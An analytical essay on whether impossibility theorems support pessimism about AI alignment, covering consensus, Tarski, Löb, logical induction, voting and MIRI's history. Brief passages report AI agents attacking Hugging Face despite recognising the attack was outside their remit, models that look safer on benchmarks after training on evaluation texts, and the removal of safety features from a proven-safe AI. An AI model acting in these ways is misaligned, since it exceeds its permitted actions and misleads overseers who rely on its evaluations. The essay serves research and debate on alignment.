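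If an impossibility disappears under a weaker requirement, the pessimist has to explain why people need the perfect version. But the weaker requirement must still be worth meeting. Requiring a lock to keep burglars out only on weekdays, for example, would not be.

### Computers that can't agree

In a well-known example from computing, several computers hold copies of the same bank accounts and must agree whether to accept a payment. They can communicate only by sending messages, which may take any length of time to arrive, and one computer may crash without warning. A computer waiting for a reply can't tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. If it keeps waiting, it may wait forever. If it goes ahead and the other is only slow, the two may decide differently.

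Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement under these conditions. If a procedure can lead to either decision and never lets two computers decide differently, some order of messages will keep them undecided forever.

Michael Ben-Or published a way around this in 1983, when the theorem was known but had not yet appeared in a journal. In his method, a computer that sees no clear majority for either decision can pick one at random and start another round. If enough of the random picks match, there is a majority and the computers can finish.

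His protocol has more steps than this, but a simple calculation shows why it works. Five fair coins all land the same way once in 16 rounds on average. The chance that they haven't done so after 100 rounds is about 0.16%, and it shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The computers therefore reach agreement with probability one. The theorem is still true, because the coins could in principle disagree for ever, but the probability of that is zero.

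The computers never reach different decisions, so the weaker requirement gives up only the certainty of finishing. But finishing can take a very long time. Fifty coins all land the same way on average once in 2⁴⁹ rounds, or about 563 trillion. Later protocols avoid this delay by letting the computers share a coin.

### Truth, up to an arbitrarily small error

Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem is an obstacle for an agent that has to reason about whether its own beliefs are true. Tarski proved that no language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Logicians can number the sentences of such a language, so that statements about numbers double as statements about sentences. If some formula picked out exactly the true sentences, they could use it to write a sentence G that amounts to "G is not true". G would then be true exactly when it was not true, so no such formula can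 exist. Yampolskiy modelled his order "Disobey!" on the same paradox, but Tarski's version doesn't share its weakness, because G would be an ordinary statement about numbers.

One traditional response is to accept that sentences like G are neither true nor false. In an extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász find this unsatisfying because it puts no limit on how many sentences are left undefined. They propose a language that can express how probable each of its sentences is, but not which ones are true.

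That change isn't enough on its own, because the paradox returns with the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If the agent knows that it gives the sentence a probability below 30%, it knows that the sentence is true and should give it 100%. If the agent knows that it gives the sentence 30% or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it 0%.

The four researchers therefore weakened a second requirement. The agent need not know its own probabilities exactly, but only to within any margin, however small. For every sentence φ and any numbers a and b,

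if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent can now give the troublesome sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it doesn't know whether the value is below 30%. It gives a 30% chance that the value is slightly below, which is the same probability it gives the sentence.

MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The agent can no longer answer exact questions about its own probabilities, but this seems a minor loss, since few people need to know whether they are exactly 30% sure of something. A bigger drawback is that the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to calculate them. The researchers found this version only after a week of proving that others couldn't work or wouldn't help a self-modifying AI.

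Another attempt to get around Tarski's theorem has had less success. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, look for probabilities that a reasoner could use, covering all the sentences of arithmetic. Ideally a program could compute these probabilities, but at the very least some formula of arithmetic should define them.

Mercier and colleagues start with a framework from 1982 by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula can define such probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which no formula can do. Gaifman and Snir had proposed requiring a formula only for the probabilities of simple statements about observations, since these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic, which was the reason for choosing such a rich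 language.

The framework's conditions also aren't independent. One condition is that the probability of "some number has this property" is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. This follows from an assumption built into the other conditions, that every possible world contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A designer who drops the condition but keeps the assumption therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility.

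The most natural weaker requirement replaces truth with provability. A formula can then define the probabilities, but still no program can compute them. If provable sentences have probability 1 and refutable ones have probability 0, a program that computed the probabilities could tell the two kinds apart. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, even if it may give any answer for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable.

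### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a replacement has to decide whether to trust the result. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building agents very like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obvious design is an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action is good. To approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, this agent would have to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true.

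Löb's theorem prevents an agent of this design from trusting a successor that uses the same axioms. If a system of axioms proves "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", it already proves φ itself. An agent that could prove this for every φ, including "0 = 1", would therefore prove that 0 = 1. The agent can trust only successors with weaker axioms, which can trust only successors with weaker axioms still. After enough successors, the axioms are too weak to justify any action.

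The weaker requirement is well-founded confidence instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it each day. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

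Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the prices of the three possible outputs add up to $1.10. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.10, pay out $1 later and keep 10 cents. If prices were wrong by this much on infinitely many days, the trader could profit without limit. The sum of a logical inductor's prices for such outputs must therefore approach $1, even if computing the output would take centuries.

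The same criterion gives a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it now gives the statement at least about 70%. As in the response to Tarski's theorem, the threshold has to be slightly blurred. The inductor also comes to trust its axioms, in a limited sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer. But the probability it gives to the axioms being consistent in general settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1.

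Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same method to the halting problem. If a computer can efficiently write out a list of programs that all eventually stop, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that the nth program stops, however long that program takes to run. If the programs on the list never stop, the inductor learns not to expect them to stop within any computable number of steps, even if nobody can prove that they run for ever. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, because the inductor can't always distinguish a program that runs for ever from one that takes an extremely long time to stop.

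These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues give poor bounds on how quickly they take effect. They also prove that a logical inductor would still count as one if all its beliefs on the 23rd day were replaced with nonsense. The theorems would not protect an agent that had to decide that day whether to switch on its successor. Garrabrant and colleagues call the program "ultimately impractical", partly because it wastes computing power, and note that it doesn't make decisions.

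Getting rid of the obstacle from Löb's theorem also didn't produce an agent that trusts its successor. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. Twelve years later, the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

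### The mathematician and the troll

Using probabilities can also create a new obstacle. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of reasoning agents, showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that a "troll" who tells a mathematician only the truth can push the mathematician's beliefs up and down without limit.

The mathematician is a program that gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability. The probabilities respect basic logic, and no theorem has probability zero. Whenever the troll shows it a theorem, the program updates by Bayes' rule, ruling out the possibilities in which the theorem is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

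Suppose he gives some unproved sentence x a probability of 50%, and the troll wants to lower it. The troll looks for a theorem t that the mathematician would think no more than 50% likely if x were true. There is always one, because otherwise his probabilities would separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do. Suppose he would give t a probability of 40% if x were true. The possibilities are then:

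- x and t are both true: 20%
- x is true and t is false: 30%
- x is false: 50%

The troll now shows him a proof of "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is. The proof rules out the possibility that x is true and t is false, so the probability of x falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Each time the troll repeats this with another theorem, the odds on x at least halve. After ten theorems they are at most 1 to 1,024. To raise the probability again, the troll does the same with "not x".

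Demski illustrates the troll's trick with the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory which implies that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces that fit together to make two balls, each the size of the original. Someone who learns this may well begin to doubt the axiom, and reasonably so. The mathematician reacts just as reasonably to each theorem, but the troll chooses which theorems he sees.

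This impossibility survived the first change Demski tried. He had hoped the mathematician would do better by updating on the fact that a theorem has a proof, instead of on the theorem itself, but the troll can manipulate the mathematician either way. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski argued that a weaker troll, who can't halve the odds each time, could also succeed, which ruled out some other ways around the problem. He also came to doubt his own assumptions, and says in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that he had included some of them because he hoped they would be enough for a solution.

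Sam Eisenstat found a way around the impossibility, which Demski reported in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Eisenstat's mathematician imagines that nature announces sentences one at a time, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero probability. Nature skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by basic logic. When somebody proves a theorem, the mathematician updates on nature having announced that sentence next.

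So the assumption that changed is what the mathematician counts as evidence. He is still a program that uses Bayes' rule, and his probabilities still respect basic logic, but he now treats each sentence as drawn at random by nature, no matter who actually chose it.

The troll can now move the probability of x only within limits. As long as the announcements leave x open, x could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability can't fall below its chance of being drawn. Likewise, its probability can't rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not x". Eisenstat also showed that the probabilities converge, and that their limits depend only on which sentences nature announces, not on their order.

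A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the limits can be very wide. The chances of all the sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. The limits don't stop a troll from moving the probability of any other sentence between 1% and 99%. Another commenter called the solution "a bit cheaty" because the mathematician never learns that somebody is choosing what he sees. After seeing a thousand carefully selected theorems, he still expects the next one to come from the original distribution.

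Logical inductors aren't trollable in Demski's sense either, but they get there by giving up strict Bayesian updating.

### Voting by lottery

An impossibility in voting theory holds up much better when we weaken its requirement. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, every voting rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for lying about their preferences. Like Arrow's theorem, theirs covers only rules that leave nothing to chance. Coin flips had helped the computers, so it was natural to ask whether a lottery would help voters.

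In 1977 Gibbard showed that letting a voting rule use chance hardly helps to avoid the impossibility. If there are at least three options, no voter can improve their expected result by lying, and the rule never picks an option when everybody prefers the same alternative, then the rule must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws one voter according to fixed chances and picks that voter's favourite.

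Drawing a name from a hat and letting that person choose is fairer than having a permanent dictator, and nobody has a reason to lie. But this method can miss a good compromise. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each have a different favourite dish, worth 10 to that person and 0 to the other two, while curry is worth 9 to everybody. Drawing a name never leads to curry, and each of them can expect only about 3.3. By Gibbard's theorem, any lottery that doesn't amount to drawing a name would break one of his two conditions, in this vote or some other.

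Chance worked for the computers because their disagreement could last only if one unlucky event followed another for ever, and coin flips make that vanishingly unlikely. A lottery over voting rules only mixes existing rules, without making the bad cases rare, and the honest rules available are all poor because each either depends on a single voter or allows only two options to win. Chance can also work against the designer. In the work of Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking, unhackable proxies existed for a machine with finitely many policies, but no useful ones remained once it could choose by lottery.

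The successes are also a poor guide to how often relaxation works. The responses to Tarski and Löb are closer to one success than two, because both came from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and both replaced certainty with probability. Researchers also seldom write up the relaxations that failed before they found one that worked. A pessimist may therefore be right about some other obstacle, and the only way to find out is to weaken that obstacle's own requirements. For example, the plan to drop the assumption of complete preferences should be judged by whether it helps with shutdown.

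In large elections, the impossibility in Gibbard's theorem can also be avoided by allowing voters to gain slightly from lying. Suppose a million people vote, and officials draw 1,000 ballots at random and declare the most popular first choice among them the winner. Each voter has a 1 in 1,000 chance that his ballot counts. If his favourite option is worth 10 to him and his least favourite 0, lying can raise his expected result by at most 0.01, which most people wouldn't bother about. The drawback is that the wrong option may win a close election. The method also doesn't help when there are only three voters, as with Ann, Bob and Cat. Drawing one of their ballots is the same as drawing from the hat, and so is drawing two and tossing a coin if they differ. If officials count all three, a voter whose favourite has no other support may do better by voting for his second choice.

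## What a theorem would have to show to justify pessimism

A theorem proving that alignment is hopeless would have to show, roughly, that every system that people could build with given resources and that reaches a given level of usefulness has at least a given probability of violating a safety property, however they train and check it. It would also have to show that the violation leads to grave harm.

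A theorem that shows less can still be true and important, but anyone who cites it to justify pessimism has to supply the missing parts. The probability of a violation and the probability that a violation leads to grave harm matter as much as the rest. Suppose every useful system has at least a 20% chance of violating the property within a century, and at least half of such violations lead to grave harm. Then building one carries a risk of at least 10%. If only one violation in a thousand led to grave harm, the guaranteed risk would be only 0.02%.

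### A property worth having and a machine worth building

A safety property is a condition that a system meets or breaks, such as never stopping its operators from switching it off. An impossibility proof is stronger when it rules out a modest property than when it rules out an ambitious one. If nobody can build a useful machine that refrains from killing everyone, then nobody can build one that refrains from killing everyone and also makes them happy, but the reverse doesn't follow. Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" paradox is about obeying every possible order, a property so ambitious that hardly anybody wants it.

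A property that covers every later consequence is also too ambitious. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless until a pathogen appears that depends on a very similar bond, and then the same knowledge could help somebody do harm. No AI can rule that out, and neither can a human chemist. Großmann draws a comparison with the law of negligence, in which a court judges an act by what the person could have known at the time. The property in a theorem should likewise depend on what the AI could have known when it acted.

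Without the usefulness floor, the target statement is false, since people can meet almost any safety property by building something that does nothing. The floor has to be high enough that somebody would want a machine that meets it. If people could build safe machines for accounting but not for scientific research, the pessimist would still have a strong case, because somebody would probably build an unsafe research machine anyway.

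One result that Großmann cites includes a usefulness floor. In a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues (2026), an AI can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, and any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second. A locksmith who answers questions by telephone has the same problem, because instructions good enough to get a woman into her own house will also get a burglar into it. He could tell every caller to wait for a visit, which would help the woman more slowly and the burglar hardly at all. The theorem allows this, because the woman no longer gets full help. It therefore shows that safety requires giving up some usefulness in this model, but not how much.

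### Every design and every test

Most theorems about checking programs show that each checker fails on some system, whereas the target statement requires every useful system to fail. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), an earlier version of the paper with the "Disobey!" paradox, quotes a "theorem" with a similar flaw. It concerns the "global" control problem of preventing any advanced AI anywhere from escaping human control. The proof starts with an AI that somebody has proved safe. Another person takes the program apart, removes the safety features and distributes copies, so an unsafe AI exists.

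This shows that unsafe AI is possible, which nobody doubted, and it is a good reason to guard the code of powerful systems. But the proof begins by assuming that a safe system exists, so it can hardly show that safe systems are impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) has a more careful title, because a rulebook that misses some safe programs could still certify thousands of others, including the one somebody wants to run. Gumbau Mezquita is similarly careful in his main theorem about fixed systems, which states that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably". That leaves open a procedure that sometimes returns "don't know".

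Even if safe systems exist, people may not be able to build one reliably. Suppose a thousand candidate systems pass every test that people can run, and only ten of them are safe. Someone who picks one at random has a 99% chance of getting an unsafe one. A pessimist could therefore rely on a theorem showing that no way of designing, training and checking a useful system gives people more than a small chance of getting a safe one. For practical purposes, this would be as bad as if safe systems didn't exist.

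To justify pessimism, a theorem would have to allow people all the information they would really have. Developers can read a system's code and weights, run it on millions of inputs, stop it halfway through training and start again. Some theorems allow much less, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's, in which the machine observes only a person's behavior. Großmann also cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient filter that reads only the prompts can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also find settings in which filtering the answers is intractable. These are serious limits on filters, but developers can do more than filter, and the researchers constructed the models specifically for the proof.

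Real tests may also give people less information than they seem to. Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models further on texts that describe how evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A benchmark score may therefore make a model look safer than it is. A pessimist could reasonably assume poor tests in a theorem, but the theorem would then apply only while the tests stayed poor.

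### How small a chance

A common impossibility claim is that no AI can be 100% safe. This is probably true, since bridges and aspirin aren't 100% safe either. But the claim is consistent with both a very small risk and a very large one. If a disaster has the same chance p of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Chance each year | Chance over a century |
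|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |

Someone who had proved only that p is above zero couldn't say which row we are in.

Anything with a chance above zero will happen eventually if that chance stays the same. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years as engineers learn from their mistakes, the total chance of disaster never exceeds about 18%, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero. To show that disaster is certain eventually, a pessimist would have to prove that the yearly risk can't keep falling like this.

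The figures also have to cover all the systems in use. If a thousand independent systems each have a one-in-a-million chance of disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is again 9.5%. Großmann adds that a system that copies itself could spread a single failure to many others, and that competition may favour systems that drift away from what their makers wanted. Either could make the real risk much higher than the risk calculated for one system.

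Yampolskiy thinks anything short of certainty is too little. He writes that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", and that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also expects that society won't tolerate mistakes from machines, even if they make fewer than people do.

The phrase "partial safety" confuses how bad a disaster is with how likely it is. A parachute that opens halfway won't save a parachutist, but he should still prefer a parachute that fails once in a million jumps to one that fails once in a hundred. The acceptable failure rate does have to be lower for a superintelligence than for a car, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths.

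Doing without AI can't guarantee survival either, because people already run some risk of extinction from asteroids, wars and diseases. If a very safe AI reduced those risks by more than it added, refusing to build it would be the more dangerous choice. I know of no good way to estimate whether it would, but anyone who insists on 100% safety leaves out that comparison. Yampolskiy describes a middle position, in which people give up some capability for some control, and writes that such a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no such thing as partial safety.

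He does once consider a weaker requirement, writing that even an approximate method for sorting all possible minds into safe and unsafe ones is probably impossible to learn, because too many features matter. He doesn't prove this, and a company that wants one safe machine doesn't have to sort all possible minds.

The proof Yudkowsky asked for does allow for a low total chance of failure. Besides a proof about AIs that rewrite themselves, he would accept one showing that nobody can keep an AI's decisions tied to the results its programmers intended while its model of the world keeps changing. That would be a no-go theorem about ontological crises, much stronger than the two-state example. Nobody seems to have published either proof.

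### From a violation to a disaster

A system can violate a safety property without causing a catastrophe. Großmann mentions the 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident" because the agents recognised that the attack was outside what they were meant to do and carried on. The attack clearly violated a sensible safety property, which is worrying, but it fell far short of the grave harm described in the target statement. Großmann also points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and that a misaligned one may never cause any.

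A theorem about violations needs a further argument about their consequences, as Thorstad said of Thornley's shutdown theorem. That argument will probably never be purely mathematical, since it depends on how much power people give the machine, how fast they notice that something is wrong and whether they can undo the damage.

The table compares the main theorems with the parts of the target statement.

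| Theorem | What it rules out | Usefulness floor | What it covers | Tolerance of error | What people may know | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, "Disobey!" | Obeying every order | None | Anything that takes orders | None | Makes no difference | Not shown |
| Thornley, First Theorem | Leaving the shutdown button alone | Argued, not proved | Agents that meet six conditions | No figure | Not modelled | Disputed by Thorstad |
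| Krakovna and Kramár | Most goals favouring shutdown | None | Most reward functions that fit the training | A share of functions | Training results | Not shown |
| Nayebi, single reward | Meeting all five shutdown requirements | None | One-reward agents in certain environments | None | Not modelled | Partly assumed |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Guaranteed translation, except for natural latents | None | Pairs of agents, in the worst case | Some | That both models predict the same | Not shown |
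| Armstrong and Mindermann | Learning wishes from behaviour and simplicity | None | Methods with no normative assumptions | A large error in some case | All behaviour, nothing else | Not shown |
| Skalse and colleagues | A simplified reward that nothing can hack | None | Machines free to use any policy | None | The true reward | Not shown |
| Eckersley, on populations | Keeping all four judgements | None | Every ranking, human or machine | At least 25% for one judgement | Makes no difference | Not shown |
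| Alfonseca and colleagues | Detecting harm in every program | Harmless programs must run | Every checker, not every system | None | The whole program | Part of the construction |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Infallible, complete, quick certification | None | Every general checker | None | The whole system | Not shown |
| Yao, on checking | Quick checks for every system | None | Every checker, on a standard conjecture | Below 1 in 2ᵐ | The whole system | Not shown |
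| Mattsson and colleagues | Helping good users without helping bad ones | Full help | AIs that can't tell users apart | None | Not who is asking | Depends on the users |

None of the twelve theorems has every part. Together they would justify pessimism only if each supplied a part that another lacked, and for the same systems. Yampolskiy treats them as adding up when he writes that solving the control problem would mean that several established results were wrong. But the last column, grave harm, is nearly empty, and combining theorems that don't address grave harm can't show that it would occur.

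### Does a safe superintelligence exist?

Some people think they can refute the pessimist by proving that an aligned superintelligence must exist, even though they can't say what it looks like. Mathematicians call such a proof nonconstructive. John Nash gave a famous one for Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and one of them always wins. An extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. So if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player, and win. They can't both win, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't identify any of its moves.

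The argument about superintelligence starts by supposing that a group of wise people could bring about some good state of the world with their hands and voices. What they would have to do and say amounts to a finite list of instructions. A computer program can hold any finite list, so some program gives exactly these instructions. Therefore, any good result that people could reach, some AI could reach too.

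Critics have found several weaknesses in this argument. Most people wouldn't call a list of instructions a superintelligence, and it counts as one only if the word covers whatever produces the best result. A real machine also takes time to compute and gives off heat, so it affects the world through more than its answers. Finally, safety has to last, and the pessimist may believe that good outcomes are possible only where no superintelligence exists, because any real one would keep improving itself until something went wrong. Defenders reply that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at restraint, and could choose not to modify itself.

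The argument refutes the claim that no program could, even in principle, give advice as good as the best human advice. But it does little to help anyone build that program. If the instructions involved only 1,000 yes-or-no choices, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of instructions, and the proof gives no way to tell which is the good one. In terms of the target statement, the argument shows that a safe system exists but not that people could find it.

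A commenter on *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post that proposes a prize for proving alignment impossible, comes closer to a method by suggesting that people simulate the most intelligent and moral humans and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The post's author answers that a moral person with that much power would face new temptations, and might fail when run at 20,000 or 30,000 times normal speed.

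Time is also a problem, because simulated people running at 10,000 times normal speed would live through 10,000 years in each of ours. If their chance of going badly wrong were only one in a million per simulated year, it would be about 1% in each of our years and 63% over one of our centuries. So the proposal needs people whose morals last much longer than anyone has been able to observe. But it only requires a copy of something we know exists, which makes it much less of a leap than searching through 10³⁰¹ lists.

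Ordinary humans are the other standard example. Yudkowsky, in a passage on counterexamples that Yampolskiy quotes, points out that a claim about every possible mind also covers human minds, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer". A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* calls humans a "highly suggestive example" of something like alignment, since people often choose not to take heroin, but adds that it probably wouldn't last if their abilities grew without limit. Someone replied that this isn't an example of alignment at all.

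The reply has a point, because a woman who refuses heroin is sticking to her own aims, whereas an aligned AI has to serve other people's. Parents are a better example, because they are far more capable than their baby and mostly want it to do well. But evolution produced parents over a very long time, and babies didn't design them. Parents therefore show that a mind can care about weaker ones, but not that the weaker ones can build such a mind. According to the prize proposal, chimpanzees could not have controlled us if they had created us.

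### The same standard for good news

Theorems offered in support of optimism should be judged in the same way. To justify optimism, a theorem would have to show that people could build, with given resources, a system that reaches a given level of usefulness and violates a suitable safety property with at most a small given probability. It would also have to provide a method for finding that system. The theorem would need to cover only one system, whereas a theorem justifying pessimism would have to cover all of them, but it would still have to specify the resources, level of usefulness, safety property and probability.

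De Blanc has a method for the corridor, since his program found the map. But an agent in a five-position corridor has no practical use, and nobody knows whether the method would work for an agent that reasons about the whole world.

Melo and colleagues' system, in which a judge program checks every output, does better on usefulness and covers every input. But its safety property is weak, because it requires only that the judge approve the output.

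With the weights and errors used earlier, Nayebi's agent with five rewards had at most about a 12% chance of failing in one round of its game. Over ten independent rounds, that limit allows up to about a 72% chance of at least one failure. More accurate learning would lower the limit, but anyone who cites the theorem has to say how accurate the learning is.

All three results are progress, and they refute the claim that nothing of the kind could ever work. But they are about as far from showing that a superintelligence can be safe as the theorems in the table are from showing that it can't.

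### Ten million dollars for a proof

The prize proposal takes its title from a worry of the 1940s. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it wouldn't. The proposal considers what would have happened if the calculation had shown, clearly enough for everybody to see, that it would. The world would have been frightening, but governments could have secured the uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. If nobody had done the calculation in that world, the test on 16 July 1945 would have killed everyone.

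The author thinks a clear proof that alignment is impossible would help in the same way, by making it much easier to regulate companies and put pressure on governments. The author suggests a $10 million prize for such a proof. The organisation offering it would first consult experts and define "alignment" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person at most things). If there is no proof to find, nobody has to pay. Yampolskiy quotes Christiano, who also thought that learning the problem was impossible could help, because people would find it easier to agree not to build dangerous AI.

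The first difficulty in the comments was what the proof would be a proof of. The author explained that it should show that nobody can guarantee alignment as AI grows more and more intelligent. One commenter then listed four things that "impossible" might mean:

1. No aligned system can exist.
2. No provably aligned system can exist.
3. No general procedure can tell whether any given system is aligned.
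4. An unaligned system can exist.

The commenter thought that the first two were obviously false, the fourth was true, and the third was the one that resembled the halting problem. Nobody has settled the first two for superintelligence, so calling them obviously false is premature, but the commenter is right about the third. Another commenter asked why the resemblance would matter, since people can still write programs that stop despite the halting problem. To block alignment, a theorem would have to show that people can't prove even a single useful system safe. The commenter who made this point knew of no such theorem for any problem.

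The same commenter doubted that proving "you can't be mathematically certain this is aligned" would stop a company that felt 99.9% certain. And if the world could be persuaded that nobody should launch an AGI without a mathematical proof that it was aligned, the policy argument would be mostly won even without the theorem. I think this is the best objection to the prize, because the theorem would affect policy only in a world that had already accepted the standard Yampolskiy wants.

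Other critics doubted that a proof would impress anyone who wasn't already worried. The author imagined a senator confronting a chief executive with the proof. A critic replied that the executive would say one of its assumptions doesn't apply to his company's system and another is science fiction. The author accepted this and planned to revise the proposal by working backwards from that conversation.

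The executive might even be right. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would do nothing, not because their arithmetic was wrong. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. A proof about AI would likewise depend on whether its assumptions described the machine that somebody built. One commenter thought that any such proof would have to be about a particular kind of AI, since humans show that some minds can hold human values. It would then leave other kinds of AI open, as a proof that atom bombs are too dangerous to build would leave people free to build hydrogen bombs.

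Another commenter recalled the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who proved that supply can equal demand in every market at once under very demanding conditions. Some people concluded that real markets are nothing like that, and others that real markets must be pretty good.

Several people asked whether a proof that alignment is possible should also win. Mathematical prizes usually reward a proof either way, and the author agreed that this one should, but worried that a possibility proof might make people feel safe before anyone had built a safe machine. The author also expected settling the definitions to be harder than raising the money. The organisers would have to set numerical thresholds too, because a proof that every useful AI goes wrong at least once in ten billion years would satisfy a loose definition of impossibility but hardly be worth $10 million.

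## How impossibility claims entered alignment pessimism, and what failed attempts support

No published theorem shows that alignment is hopeless, yet some of the people who have worked on it longest have nearly given up. MIRI is the best-known example. In documents explaining why it lost hope, it cites failed projects, "unsolvable" approaches and a shortage of time. These are separate reasons and support different conclusions.

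### A project that failed

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports on research that MIRI started in 2017. Nate Soares, then its executive director, was most excited by a search for new foundations for AI that people could align. The search avoided the usual way of training neural networks. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had run the project badly, the theory behind it was flawed, or the subject was just that difficult. Only the last explanation would be much evidence about alignment, since the first two would mostly be evidence about MIRI.

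Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because MIRI kept most of the research private. The effort was also fairly small. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, and some of that went to moving staff during the pandemic.

MIRI didn't behave as if it had proved the project impossible. Soares and others still had some hope in the theory, and a few researchers stayed on to try to rescue it. Nobody who understands Wantzel's proof tries to rescue a compass-and-straightedge method for trisecting angles. Soares also gave a reason for dropping the project that was unrelated to impossibility: the work was going too slowly. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline", so it was better to switch to a project that might be ready before the first AGI.

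In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a much gloomier post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. According to a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the post claims that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy or is on track to find one. It recommends maximising the log odds of survival by thinking of the work as dying with dignity.

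The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. On a logarithmic scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. This gives people a reason to keep working when the chance is tiny. But the advice to keep working makes sense only if survival is possible, because otherwise the odds would be zero and nothing anyone did could raise them.

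The reply accepts the goal but calls the talk of dying demotivating. It suggests "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from card games, where an out is a card that could still win a losing hand. A player who has proved that he has no outs can't follow this advice either.

### "Unsolvable", but not in principle

Two months later Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. The preface to MIRI's copy states that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work. Nor does he claim that human scientists couldn't solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

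His example of a simple idea comes from the history of neural networks. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through a function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends an error signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by this slope and by the weights. Unless large weights make up for it, ten layers of sigmoids shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million. The function max(x, 0) has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal in this way. Although the function is simple, researchers took decades to discover and adopt it.

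Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that people will face the dangerous moment with the equivalent of sigmoids. It also shows that a field can miss an easy answer for decades, which is a reason not to infer impossibility from a lack of progress.

He also sets a very low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Theorems that 100% safety is impossible therefore have no bearing on his case.

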